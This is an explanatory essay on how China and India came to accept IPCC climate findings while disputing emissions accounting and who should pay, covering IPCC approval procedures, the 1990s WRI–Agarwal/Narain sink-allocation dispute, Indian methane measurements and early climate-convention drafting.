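# How China and India came to accept climate science while contesting who should pay

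## How governments approve climate science, and what accepting it means

Governments commission, review and approve scientific assessments of climate change through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, founded in 1988. Volunteer scientists write long reports assessing the published research, and governments then negotiate the wording of a short summary. The panel does no research of its own. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of warming and adaptation to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means cutting emissions. The panel completed rounds of reports in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, and is preparing a seventh.

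In the 1990s and early 2000s, officials and experts in China and India disputed parts of these assessments. Both governments later accepted the physical findings but insisted that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should pay most of the cost. It is hard to tell whether they changed their minds about the risk or only about what they would gain by acknowledging it. The answer matters to anyone who hopes that a shared scientific assessment can bring rival governments closer together, including the governments that now commission such assessments of artificial intelligence. The question is hard partly because "accept" has a technical meaning in IPCC procedure and a much looser one elsewhere.

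### Why governments took control in 1988

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a larger rise in global temperature than any in human history. Most came from developed countries, and all attended as individuals. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes how Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme and had just helped negotiate a convention on the ozone layer, wanted a similar one for climate and wrote to the US Secretary of State to press for action.

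American agencies could not agree on a reply. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the contentious science first. The Department of Energy complained that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policy. They could all accept an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing the science. It delayed a decision, as some wanted, while making an eventual treaty more feasible for those who wanted one.

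The two UN agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions had already set up a purely expert body, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, in 1986. It had six eminent members, no money and no duty to report to any government, and the officials who would have to carry out climate policy barely knew what it was doing. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chairman, thought that developing countries in particular would not trust assessments made without their scientists and policymakers, and asked a colleague whether "global credibility demands global representation". By Agrawala's count, 14 countries from outside the OECD, the group of industrialized economies, attended the first plenary session in 1988; 48 attended in 1990 and 98 in 1995. Even so, evidence on impacts in developing countries stayed thin, and the reports often drew global conclusions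 from data on a few rich countries.

### From outline to line-by-line approval

Governments enter the process well before the final session. Under the IPCC's rules of procedure (2013), a scoping meeting drafts an outline for a report, and the panel of governments decides whether to go ahead and sets the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. The bureau of each Working Group, a small elected group, chooses authors from these nominees and other experts, and each chapter team should include at least one author from a developing country. Experts review the first draft, then experts and governments review the second, with each government sending a single integrated set of comments. The authors revise again, and governments comment in writing once more on the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most ministers and journalists will read.

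Delegates then go through the summary line by line in an approval session, while scientists in the room check that each change still fits the chapters. The governing principles of the IPCC (2013) require delegates to make every effort to reach consensus. Governments also approved summaries in 1990, at a meeting in Sundsvall, Sweden, that ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at each other on the podium. The panel did not write line-by-line approval into its formal rules until 1993.

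Accounts of the approval sessions differ in tone. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, relying on the one news service allowed to observe, reported that delegates from 195 nations argued for a week over the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report, and that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened its message. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared successive versions of several summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer, by 17 percent or more. They credited the process with building joint ownership of the findings between scientists and governments. Both accounts can be right, because much of the fighting concerns emphasis. Developing countries want the summary to stress that industrialized countries produced most past emissions, while industrialized countries would rather stress that developing countries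 will produce most future ones. The rule that every sentence must match the chapters doesn't settle which to stress, because both statements are true.

Some of the cautious lines do not come from governments. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recall that new model results available for the 2007 report pointed to much faster sea-level rise. The headline figures left out these results because the methods were new and consensus on the results proved impossible.

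The rules distinguish levels of endorsement, and the difference bears on everything that follows:

- *Approval* applies to the Summary for Policymakers. It means that governments have discussed and agreed each line.
- *Acceptance* applies to the chapters underneath, which may run to a thousand pages or more. Governments do not go through them line by line. They agree only that the chapters give "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view", and the cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail".
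- *Adoption*, a middle level, applies to the longer part of the synthesis report, which delegates take section by section.

In a fact sheet for the public, the IPCC (2024) describes this process as governments acknowledging a "definitive assessment". Governments have sometimes read it more narrowly. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a set of slides by the panel's current chair, reproduces the United States' statement on the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, which said that neither the panel's acceptance of the report nor its approval of the summary meant that the United States endorsed the findings. Saudi Arabia made its acceptance conditional on recording its objection to any mention of countries' climate pledges, which in its view the panel had agreed to leave out. Smaller disagreements go in footnotes, such as Austria's refusal in 2007 to agree with a sentence on the potential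 of nuclear power.

Formal acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what a government believes. A delegation may accept a report because blocking it would isolate the country, and it may argue all night against a sentence that its own scientists think is correct.

### The climate convention

IPCC reports inform negotiations under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments hold yearly climate summits. At first the panel itself discussed elements of a possible treaty. Pearce and Mahony write that several developing countries disliked this because they feared that Western dominance of climate science would let the West dictate climate policy too. In 1990 the drafting moved to a separate negotiating committee.

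Annex I of the convention lists the countries that were developed in 1992 and the former communist states of Europe. All other members, including China and India, are "non-Annex I" countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for the listed countries, so for many years whether a country was listed mattered more than how much it emitted.

The list is based on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states must act on climate change, but not equally, and developed countries should take the lead. The text leaves open whether the difference rests on past emissions, present wealth or both, and China and India had firm views on this when the convention was drafted. Because the treaty ties duties to responsibility, a scientific statement about who emitted what also has financial consequences.

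### Five things a government can accept or contest

"Accepting climate science" can mean at least five separate things. Different groups of experts assess them, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| What is at issue | Where the IPCC deals with it | What governments argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: human emissions caused the observed warming | Working Group I | How sure scientists are, and how much natural variation explains |
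| Severity of impacts | Working Group II | How bad the damage will be, where, and how soon |
| Counting and assigning emissions | Inventory guidelines, Working Group III | Totals or emissions per person, this year or since 1850, producer or consumer |
| Economics and scenarios of mitigation | Working Group III | What cuts cost, and who makes them in the models |
| Procedure and timing | Plenary sessions | Outline, authors, mandate, schedule |

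There is now less room to argue about whether humans are warming the climate. Skea compares the 1995 assessment, which said the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence", with the sixth, which called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The economics has not become settled in the same way, because results depend on assumptions about growth, technology and how much to value the future.

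Tarsia, an invented country, has 200 million people, a coal-fired grid and a large rice harvest. At the start of an approval session, its delegation says that it sincerely accepts that humans are causing global warming, and it doesn't object to any sentence on the subject.

When the delegates reach a line on falling rice yields, Tarsia asks for weaker wording. Its agronomist points out that the studies behind the line come mostly from other climates and other varieties of rice. Her objection is reasonable, although her ministry also worries about how the sentence would affect land prices.

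The next dispute is over a chart of the largest emitters. Tarsia emits 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and its rich neighbour Norland, with 50 million people, emits 500 million, so Tarsia looks worse on the chart. But Tarsia emits 3 tonnes per person, while Norland emits 10. And 100 million of Tarsia's tonnes come from making goods that Norlanders buy. If the chart assigned those emissions to the buyer, Tarsia's total would be 500 million and Norland's 600 million, reversing the ranking. Norland has also emitted far more in total since 1850. All these figures are correct and rest on the same physics, but choosing among them is a choice about responsibility.

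Tarsia then objects to a scenario in which its coal plants close by 2040. They close because the model minimizes the world's total cost, regardless of who should pay, and the cheapest emissions cuts are in Tarsia. The delegation wants the text to call the result a "modelled pathway" and to mention that Tarsians are still much poorer than Norlanders at its end. Real critics have made similar complaints. Skea's list of known problems with the scenarios includes persistent inequalities in their assumptions and the small number of modelling teams that produce them.

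Finally, Tarsia opposes the timetable for the next report. It argues that its experts need more time to review the drafts, which may be true. A later date would also delay the report until after the next round of negotiations over targets.

Tarsia's environment minister announces at home that the country has accepted the science, while a Norland newspaper reports that Tarsia obstructed it for five days. Both accounts are accurate, but neither shows what anyone in Tarsia's government thinks about the danger. A climatologist may have persuaded the cabinet to take its stance on attribution. Or the finance ministry may have noticed that the claim against Norland depends on attribution, since Norland owes nothing for its past emissions if human emissions do not cause the warming.

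### Learning and adaptation

A government's acceptance of climate science could reflect belief change or interest change. *Belief change* is a change in what a government or its experts believe about the risk. *Interest change* is a change in what a government gains or loses by acknowledging the risk, while its beliefs stay the same. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist who works on Chinese security policy, made a very similar distinction in a 1996 article on Chinese arms control. He distinguished states that *learn*, revising their picture of the world and perhaps their goals, from states that *adapt*, keeping both but changing their tactics because circumstances have made the old ones disadvantageous.

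Arms control was a good place to look for the difference, because China's conduct had changed so much. In the early 1980s, according to Medeiros (2002) in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, China directly helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and rejected the nuclear nonproliferation regime outright. Twenty years later it was an active member. In his account, American rewards and penalties brought about much of this change, but they worked much better on nuclear exports than on missile exports. He attributes the limits on American influence partly to how far China had accepted the norm, and also to its bureaucratic capacity and its other foreign policy priorities. China also came to use some of its pledges to bargain with Washington, and Medeiros thought it might go back on them.

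The distinction matters in practice because a government that has adapted can be expected to return to its earlier position if costs return to their earlier levels, while one that has learned should be slower to do so.

Belief and interest are hard to separate in practice. A government that learns its glaciers are melting gains a new interest in stopping the melting, so it matters which changed first, the belief or the interest. Interest can also lead to belief. As China made nonproliferation commitments, a community of Chinese arms control specialists grew, and these specialists then helped write and carry out the next commitments. People hired for reasons of interest may come to believe in the work. Views can also differ within a government, and the head of a weather service may be convinced years before officials at the foreign ministry are.

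*Social States*, a later book by Johnston, uses China's record in security institutions between 1980 and 2000 to divide the social side of the process into three parts. States may copy what other members of a group do (mimicking), conform to gain standing or avoid embarrassment (social influence), or be won over (persuasion). Only persuasion is belief change as defined above. Standing is a gain, though a less tangible one than money, so a government that accepts a finding to avoid looking backward has changed its conduct out of self-interest.

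In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash report on a multiyear comparison of cases from climate change to water management. They concluded that getting the science right was not enough to make an assessment influential. Potential users also had to find it *credible*, meaning that they believed its claims; *salient*, meaning that it bore on decisions they had to make; and *legitimate*, meaning that the process seemed fair and took account of their concerns. Each audience judges these qualities for itself, so a report can be credible in both London and Delhi but legitimate only in London. Efforts to raise one quality can also lower another. For example, bringing in authors from more countries may make a report more legitimate but seem less expert to some readers.

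A government can therefore reject a report without disbelieving it. A delegate who objects that foreigners wrote the chapter on his country is attacking the chapter's legitimacy, and the chapter may still be right. A government can also come to accept the science without new evidence about the climate or a new cost. If its own scientists join the author teams, it may start to believe findings it has had for years because it now trusts the people reporting them.

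### Four tests

Nobody can observe a government's beliefs directly, so the two explanations have to be distinguished by their predictions. Four tests are useful, though each can mislead.

**Does the shift follow new evidence or new costs?** If a government changes position after a major assessment, a study by its own scientists or a run of disasters, the more natural reading is that its beliefs changed. If it does so after a treaty threatens it with obligations, or after someone offers money, the more natural reading is that its interests changed. Clark and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to separate an assessment's effect from everything else happening at the time. The problem is worse in climate policy because new evidence and new costs tend to arrive within a couple of years of each other. Skea's timeline pairs the First Assessment Report with the convention, the Second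 with Kyoto, the Fifth with the Paris Agreement of 2015 and the Sixth with the first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under that agreement. Timing is most informative when the evidence and the costs arrive further apart.

A government that has come to accept climate science should say much the same about it at home as abroad. Evidence of what it says at home includes internal planning papers, research assessments written for domestic readers, memoirs and leaked cables. The review comments that governments send to the IPCC are also useful, though officials write them knowing that the panel will publish them once the report is complete. A mismatch is more informative than a match, because officials who plan for severe warming in private while questioning it in public are protecting a negotiating position, whereas those who say the same thing everywhere may be sincere or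 just keeping to an agreed line.

**Does what a government accepts depend on who would pay?** Tarsia accepted the finding that supported its claims on Norland and contested the ones that would have cost it money, which looks like self-interest. But the evidence on attribution is far stronger than the evidence on the cost of cutting emissions, so a careful, disinterested reader would also accept the first more readily. A government would show self-interest more clearly if it resisted a well-supported finding because it was expensive, or embraced a shaky one because it was useful.

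**Does the government make sacrifices that bring no bargaining gain?** Statements and many pledges require little sacrifice, and even real sacrifices can have mixed motives. China made a real concession when it signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, because it had tested far fewer weapons than the United States, but it completed a planned series of tests first and gained some diplomatic credit by signing. In climate policy, closing coal plants also clears the air in cities, and subsidies for solar panels also build an export industry. Adaptation that a country funds itself is better evidence. A higher sea wall or a larger reservoir, built to withstand conditions expected only under the projections, is useful if the projections are roughly right and brings little advantage in negotiations. Building one shows that a government believes the climate is changing, but not necessarily that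 it believes humans are the cause. A poor government that builds nothing may be entirely convinced but lack the money.

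## India's dispute over who emits what, 1990–1999

In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a private research group in Washington, ranked countries by how much they were adding to global warming. The United States came first, followed by the Soviet Union, Brazil, China and India. WRI attributed 47 percent of the greenhouse gases building up in the atmosphere to developing countries. The ranking appeared in *World Resources 1990–91*, a reference book that WRI produced with the UN's environment and development programmes. Mostafa Tolba, who had earlier pressed Washington for a climate treaty, was one of the two agency heads who signed the book.

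Several Indian commentators urged the public to accept a share of the blame for global warming. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment, a pressure group in Delhi, argued against doing so in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They called the World Resources Institute's ranking of countries by emissions an example of "environmental colonialism", a phrase that a Dutch-funded study of energy policy had already used. They expected American officials to use the institute's figures in the coming talks on a climate convention.

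Agarwal and Narain accepted the greenhouse effect. They warned that warming could submerge the Maldives and a large part of India's coastline, and they cited the IPCC on how much carbon the oceans absorb. Their case against the rich countries depended on the warming being real. They had many objections to WRI's emissions data but used it anyway. By changing one step in the calculation, they removed both China and India from the list of the fifteen largest contributors.

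### Dividing the sinks

Oceans, plants and soils absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and chemical reactions in the lower atmosphere destroy most of the methane. Scientists call these processes sinks. The gas that the sinks do not remove builds up in the air and causes warming, so anyone assigning that gas to countries must first decide whose emissions the sinks removed.

The World Resources Institute (WRI) measured emissions of each gas in carbon equivalent, the amount of carbon that would cause the same warming if released as carbon dioxide. By its figures, the world emitted 8,500 million tonnes a year as carbon dioxide, of which 3,700 million stayed in the air, and 4,800 million tonnes as methane, of which 800 million stayed. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and aerosol gases that also damage the ozone layer, have no natural sink, so all 1,400 million tonnes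 stayed.

WRI assumed that each gas was absorbed at the same rate whichever country emitted it. It therefore counted about 44 percent of each country's carbon dioxide, 17 percent of its methane and all of its CFCs. India emitted 295 million tonnes as carbon dioxide, 577 million as methane and 0.7 million as CFCs. Applying the three percentages gives 128 million, 97 million and 0.7 million tonnes, a total of about 226 million, close to the 230 million in WRI's table.

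Agarwal and Narain objected that this formula gives the most credit to whoever pollutes most. It credited the United States with 2,519 million tonnes of carbon dioxide absorbed by sinks each year, but India with only 604 million tonnes, although India had 3.4 times as many people. They considered the sinks common property in which each person should have an equal share.

In a hypothetical example, country A has 100 people and emits 90 units a year, country B has 900 people and emits 60, and the sinks absorb 75 of the 150 units. If each country gets sink credit in proportion to its emissions, the credit cancels half of each country's emissions, leaving A responsible for 45 units and B for 30. If each person gets an equal share of the sinks, A's share is 7.5 units and B's is 67.5. A is then responsible for 82.5 units and B for none, with 7.5 units of B's share unused. But only 75 units accumulated,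 so B's unused 7.5 must go to A for the total to match, which reduces A's responsibility to 75.

The booklet follows the same steps for real countries:

1. Multiply the world's sink for carbon dioxide, 4,800 million tonnes, by each country's share of world population. India, with 16.2 percent, was entitled to 777 million tonnes, and the United States, with 4.7 percent, to 227 million.
2. Compare the result with what the country emitted. India emitted 295 million tonnes and so had 482 million to spare. The United States emitted 1,228 million and was about 1,001 million over its limit.
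3. Pool what the low emitters did not use and hand it out to the high emitters according to their populations. The United States gained another 192 million tonnes this way, bringing its excess down to 809 million. (One appendix gives 1,193 million because it adds the 192 instead of subtracting it, but the final totals use the right number.)
4. Do the same for methane, then add CFCs in full.

| Contribution, million tonnes of carbon equivalent a year | WRI | Agarwal and Narain |
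|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 | 1,532 |
| Soviet Union | 690 | 730 |
| Brazil | 610 | 1,017 |
| China | 380 | 32 |
| India | 230 | 0.7 |
| Japan | 220 | 140 |
| Industrialized countries' share of the total | 53% | 67% |

Under the new method, only CFCs remained in China's and India's totals. The method did not favour all poor countries. Brazil's figure rose by two-thirds, and Laos and Côte d'Ivoire entered the top fifteen, because they had few people relative to the forest they were clearing. Crowded rich countries did well, and France and Italy dropped off the list. No other countries stood to gain as much from a method based on population as China and India, which together had 38 percent of the world's people.

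Physics does not settle which method is right. Because air mixes, a molecule of carbon dioxide from Delhi is about as likely to end up in the sea as one from Detroit, so WRI's formula fairly describes what happens to the average molecule. But Agarwal and Narain were asking who had taken more than a fair share of a limited resource, which does not depend on where the average molecule ends up.

*Global Warming in an Unequal World* wrongly claimed that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions "without threatening the world's climate". India was not using its full share of the natural sinks that absorb carbon dioxide, but other countries' emissions were already filling the rest of that share. If India had doubled its emissions while everyone else carried on as before, about 128 million more tonnes would have stayed in the air each year. India had a claim to its full share, but it could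 have used it harmlessly only if another country had cut its emissions.

Subtracting an allowance also produces extreme ratios. Agarwal and Narain calculated that one American's net emissions equaled those of 8,150 Indians. Before any subtraction, the same data make the average American's emissions about nine times the average Indian's. The ratio grows so much because the subtraction leaves almost none of India's emissions to divide by.

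Large sums depended on the choice of method. Agarwal and Narain proposed that countries over their limit should buy unused allowances at $15 a tonne and pay a fine of $25 a tonne on any remaining excess. China would have received $11.3 billion a year and India $8.3 billion, about half of what India was investing in electricity. The United States would have owed nearly $45 billion.

### WRI's case and the 1992 debate

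James Gustave Speth, WRI's president, had defended his institute's view in *Environment* magazine in 1990. He agreed that industrial nations were largely responsible for the problem and had the most resources to deal with it. But he calculated that global emissions would rise by 28 percent if China and India alone raised their emissions per person to the world average, and by 68 percent if they matched France. He warned that insisting too hard on who was to blame could end in "a tragic stalemate". His critics in Delhi were looking at present and past emissions rather than the future ones that concerned him.

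The journal *Global Environmental Change* invited outside comment on the dispute, and in October 1992 the Indian magazine *Down To Earth* printed excerpts under the title "Debate renewed on blame for global warming". The views of the five contributors, from Nepal, Australia, Britain, France and China, did not split neatly along North–South lines.

Jodha (1992), who worked at a mountain research centre in Kathmandu, supported the Indian side. He added that scientists in poor countries could hardly take part in such arguments without the data and methods that analysts in rich countries had.

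Harold Brookfield, a geographer in Canberra, thought both sides had manipulated the numbers. He said the "basic flaw" in the Indian calculation was that it divided natural sinks by population, when population has nothing to do with how sinks work. He also feared that the argument would excuse growing emissions from poor countries until rich ones had cut theirs, and compared this to letting burglars off until the courts had dealt with corporate fraud. But he accepted that the burden of cutting emissions fell on the North for the time being. He also thought that politicians in countries without tropical forests found deforestation a convenient cause, and that the data did not yet justify their emphasis on it.

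Daniel Théry, a researcher in France, made the most technical attack on WRI. WRI's formula depends on the fraction of each year's methane that stayed in the air. That fraction fluctuates for natural reasons, and in some years of the 1970s the amount of methane in the air fell, leaving no accumulation to share out. Théry argued that an index that gives no answer in some years is useless for planning and that WRI should drop it. He also accused WRI's experts of knowing that the IPCC's way of comparing gases was sounder but preferring their own because it showed everyone sharing the responsibility.

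Zhao Songqiao, a geographer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found the charge of environmental colonialism too strong and thought WRI probably meant well. He was less sure than Agarwal and Narain about the warming itself. Zhao wrote that there was so far "no conspicuous evidence of the global warming hazard" and that scientists had established the "quality" of the problem but not its "quantity". He still wanted precautions before it was too late. One scientist's opinion doesn't establish Beijing's, but it shows that a person could side with the poor countries on fairness while doubting the size of the danger.

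### Survival and luxury emissions

Agarwal and Narain also asked whether anyone could equate methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field with exhaust from a car in Europe or North America. They called the farmer's emissions "survival emissions" and the driver's "luxury emissions", and complained that WRI had not tried to separate them. Indian farmers could not simply keep fewer cattle, as a rich country might eat less beef, because they needed the animals for work. In the early 1980s, India's draught animals supplied about as much power as all its electricity plants could generate.

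According to the World Resources Institute's figures, methane made up two-thirds of India's emissions before absorption but only one-third of America's. A treaty covering all greenhouse gases would therefore require relatively more of India than one covering carbon dioxide alone. In 1991 the administration of President George H. W. Bush called for a treaty covering all greenhouse gases. Some observers suspected that it wanted credit for the CFC cuts it had already agreed to make to protect the ozone layer.

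This moral argument is hard to answer, and Zhao agreed that nobody should restrict survival emissions. But the argument is about people, and both sides calculated by country. A rich family in Delhi with two cars shared India's allowance with villagers who had no electricity. The Indian formula also treated a tonne of methane from a paddy field the same as a tonne from a gas pipeline. Bangladesh, whose methane came almost entirely from rice and livestock, exceeded its methane limit, and the booklet's table lists a charge of $434 million a year for the excess. Bangladesh had a net gain overall only because it burned so little fuel.

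### Forests and rice fields

Measurement could in principle have settled part of the dispute. Clearing forests accounted for almost half of the carbon dioxide that WRI attributed to India. WRI assumed that India was still losing 1.5 million hectares of forest a year, as it had in the 1970s. The Forest Survey of India had compared satellite images from the early and middle 1980s and found a loss of 47,500 hectares a year, about 3 percent of WRI's figure. Agarwal and Narain admitted that the official figure might be far too low, but noted that even ten times that amount would be well below WRI's.

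For Brazil, WRI used the estimated forest loss in the Amazon in 1987, 8 million hectares, as the yearly average for the whole decade. Landowners had rushed to clear forest that year because a tax credit was about to end. The researcher who made the 1987 estimate put the loss at 4.8 million hectares in 1988 and less than 2.4 million in 1989. WRI acknowledged that 1987 might have been unusually high. Using a ten-year average instead cuts Brazil's estimated carbon dioxide emissions by two-thirds and, under the Indian method, raises the industrialized countries' share of the world total from 67 to 79 percent. For the United States, WRI recorded no deforestation, based on a personal communication from the US Department of Agriculture.

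The rice figures were even less reliable. Bacteria in flooded soil produce methane at rates that depend on the soil, the weather and how farmers manage the water. WRI scaled up measurements from Italian paddies and estimated that India's rice fields emitted 18 million tonnes of methane a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency, using rates from European and North American studies, estimated 37.8 million tonnes, more than a third of the estimated total for all the world's rice.

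Kandlikar and Sagar describe the Indian Methane Campaign in *Climate Change Science and Policy* (1997). Scientists began the campaign in 1991 with money from the Indian government, and nearly fifty researchers from sixteen laboratories took measurements at seventeen sites. They estimated methane emissions from India's rice fields at about 4 million tonnes a year, with a range of 3 to 6 million. The American estimate was more than nine times as high. A. P. Mitra, a physicist at the National Physical Laboratory in Delhi, published national inventories in 1992 and 1996. By the time of the second, Indian scientists had also tried the IPCC's standard method of scaling up from single fields to a whole country, and their estimate hardly changed.

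These scientists and the government that paid them knew what the results would mean for India's negotiating position, which is a reason to scrutinize the work. But the measurements are more credible than the figures they replaced because they were taken in Indian fields. The entire Indian range lay below the IPCC's 1990 range for India of 7 to 49 million tonnes. The IPCC later lowered its best guess for the world's rice fields from 100 million tonnes to 60 million, in the direction the Indian results suggested, though not nearly as far. Kandlikar and Sagar found that foreign researchers had neither refuted the Indian work nor taken it up. One reason may be that Indian scientists often published in Indian journals, since few of their colleagues could afford foreign ones.

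India had an interest in a lower number, which was probably also closer to the truth. That interest led people to check the poorly supported higher figure, which nobody else had checked.

If WRI had kept its own method but used the lowest Indian figures for both forest loss and rice, India's contribution would have fallen from about 226 million tonnes to roughly 123 million. The disputed measurements therefore account for at most a little under half of the total. The rest falls to almost nothing only if the sinks are divided equally, a choice that no measurement could confirm or refute.

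### What Indian experts doubted

Late in the decade, researchers at Harvard's Kennedy School and elsewhere began asking why international assessments had so little influence in India. For a 1997 paper, Milind Kandlikar and Ambuj Sagar interviewed an unstated number of Indian climate scientists and policy analysts, a community of fewer than a hundred people clustered in Delhi, Mumbai, Bangalore and Pune. Their 1999 article, *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India*, again drew on detailed interviews to explain why so few researchers from poorer countries took part in the field.

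Indian climate research had far less money than American research. One leading monsoon modeller, a lead author for the IPCC, had tried for five years without success to get about $10,000 for a computer to run his group's climate models. India's new climate research programme had $2.5 million to spend over five years, while the United States was spending $1.7 billion a year on its own programme. Foreign donors paid for most policy analysis and preferred studies of how India might cut its emissions, so very little work appeared on how warming would affect the country.

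India also had few contributors to the IPCC's reports. By Kandlikar and Sagar's count, 158 Americans and 3 Indians contributed to the 1995 report on the physical science, compared with 110 and 5 in 1990. India had more authors in the 1995 reports on impacts (14) and economics (7). The panel relies on published research and well-known researchers, and an Indian researcher told the interviewers that "everybody invites their friends". Some Indian participants felt that they had at least raised their concerns. Others thought their contributions did not shape the reports, and worried that a document the world would call a consensus lent authority to an unfair process. Kandlikar and Sagar noted that the IPCC had passed over the effects of a changing monsoon, although the monsoon brings India close to 80 percent of its rain.

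Frank Biermann, a German political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *Big Science, Small Impacts – in the South?* (1999) and returned to India's expert communities in a 2001 journal article. He found that international assessments had only limited influence in India. Global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had little independent research on them, and few experts from developing countries had helped write the assessments. He still rated the IPCC above one-off assessments such as the Global Biodiversity Assessment, because a body that reports repeatedly can correct itself.

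In a companion paper on how assessments affect relations between rich and poor countries, *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations*, he judged that many parts of such assessments favoured neither side. In some cases, though, the assessors had left out information, framed a problem from one point of view or chosen a method that put poor countries at a disadvantage. These cases were few, but they fed a general feeling in the South that nobody should take "international science" at face value. WRI's treatment of the sinks is the kind of choice he had in mind. WRI was not the IPCC, but its report had the UN's name on the cover, and a reader in Delhi might not have cared about the difference.

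The experts in these studies distrusted the institutions much more than the physics. Kandlikar and Sagar record nobody who doubted that human emissions warm the planet, and they say a scientific consensus on this had already emerged. In Clark and colleagues' terms, the complaints were mostly about legitimacy (who wrote the reports and chose the questions) and salience (why the reports covered the monsoon so little). Some experts also questioned the credibility of particular numbers, above all for methane, for which they had their own measurements. Interviews about institutions may mainly bring out complaints about institutions, and people short of funds and invitations have some reason to dwell on the shortage. However, the budgets and author counts support what they said.

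The views of the experts interviewed are weak evidence of what the Indian government believed, because those views may barely have reached its negotiators. The experts advised the government only when asked, and more through personal contacts than any regular channel. A single official in the environment ministry handled all IPCC business, along with other work arising from the 1992 Rio summit. Experts were sometimes left off the IPCC's lists because nobody in Delhi had passed on the request for names. Many researchers told Kandlikar and Sagar they were frustrated that analysis played so small a part in the positions India took abroad.

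The government's conduct is just as hard to interpret. Officials consulted monsoon forecasts when drawing up the annual budget, so they took climate science seriously when it concerned the next harvest. Yet in 1991 Agarwal and Narain were "appalled" that the environment ministry had not objected to WRI's ranking. The ministry may have accepted the figures, failed to see what they implied, or had more urgent things to do in a year of financial crisis. By 1997, according to Kandlikar and Sagar, when Indian policymakers voiced concern about climate change abroad, they were mainly worried about how global limits on emissions would affect economic growth. Officials could have voiced this worry whether they thought the danger of climate change was exaggerated or were convinced of it but feared the cost of cutting emissions more.

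## China and India in the drafting of the climate convention, 1988–1992

China and India demanded fair treatment in their first drafts for the climate convention, submitted in June 1991. In their main proposals, neither government denied that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, though both wanted more research. India's delegate made both points in one speech, and in 1990 Chinese ministries had already blamed rich countries for past emissions. The two governments therefore did not turn to fairness only after losing an argument about the science.

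### Who took part

The talks drew on the IPCC's First Assessment Report of 1990. Developing countries complained that they were barely involved in the work, and the panel set up a special committee to increase their participation. Attendance at its sessions rose quickly, but few Indians contributed to the report on the physical science. At least one Chinese scientist, Ding Yihui, held a senior position. He studied monsoons and extreme rainfall and was a vice-chairman of Working Group I during the first assessment, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Observations*.

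Developing countries also wanted the treaty negotiated outside the panel. They doubted that the IPCC process, which a United Nations history of the convention calls "scientifically focused", would address their concerns, and they rejected a negotiating committee under the two UN agencies that had founded the panel. In December 1990 the UN General Assembly, where developing countries had a large majority, created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee instead. It held five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992, with participants from more than 150 states, according to *A Brief History of the Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

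Delegations to the new forum were still unequal. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee (AALCC), an intergovernmental body that sent observers, noted that travel funding had brought in more developing countries. But most of them sent only one person, and the negotiating committee's two working groups met at the same time, so a lone delegate who followed the debate over emissions and money missed the one over institutions. China and India had more staff than most poor countries, which helps explain why others supported their drafts.

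At the first session, near Washington, governments settled little except procedure, but they did agree on a mandate under which each country's contribution would be "equitably differentiated" according to its responsibilities and level of development. Rich and poor countries had accepted the idea of unequal duties four months before China or India submitted a text.

### How China formed its position

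China's government began coordinating its climate policy in 1988. Yang's *Domestic Constraints and International Forces* describes how the government divided the work among four agencies as formal talks approached. The State Meteorological Administration assessed the science and led the group. The State Science and Technology Commission handled responses to climate change, the National Environmental Protection Agency studied impacts, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs led the delegation.

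Yang's account draws on research by Elizabeth Economy, an American political scientist who studied Chinese climate policy in those years. *The evolution of China's climate change policy* (Lai, 2021) draws on her research at second hand and describes a 1990 meeting at which officials wrote guidelines for all of China's environmental negotiations. The officials decided that the environment should not come at the expense of economic development. They held that developed countries were historically responsible for environmental damage and greenhouse gas emissions, and so should pay for carrying out treaties and supply technology below the market price. They also held that no country should interfere in how another used its natural resources.

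According to Lai, the foreign ministry, the State Planning Commission, the environment agency and the science commission wrote these guidelines. He does not list the meteorological administration, which represented China on the IPCC. If his list is complete, the planners responsible for economic growth helped write the document that set out who was to blame, but the agency that knew most about the uncertainties did not.

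The meteorologists treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to do research, while the diplomats could also use it as a reason to keep obligations vague. Neither use conflicted with the guidelines. A government that blames rich countries for the damage has to accept that emissions do damage, but it doesn't have to know how fast the planet will warm or how much rain will fall on Sichuan.

China submitted its draft articles on 19 June 1991, the opening day of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's second session in Geneva. The committee's *Compilation of Possible Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991) sets China's article on general obligations beside those of other governments. China proposed that countries cooperate in research "in order to better understand and assess the effects of human activities on climate". This was standard treaty language. A draft that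 Britain had circulated contains almost the same sentence, and both follow the wording of the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. The clause is therefore weak evidence of what officials in Beijing believed about the science.

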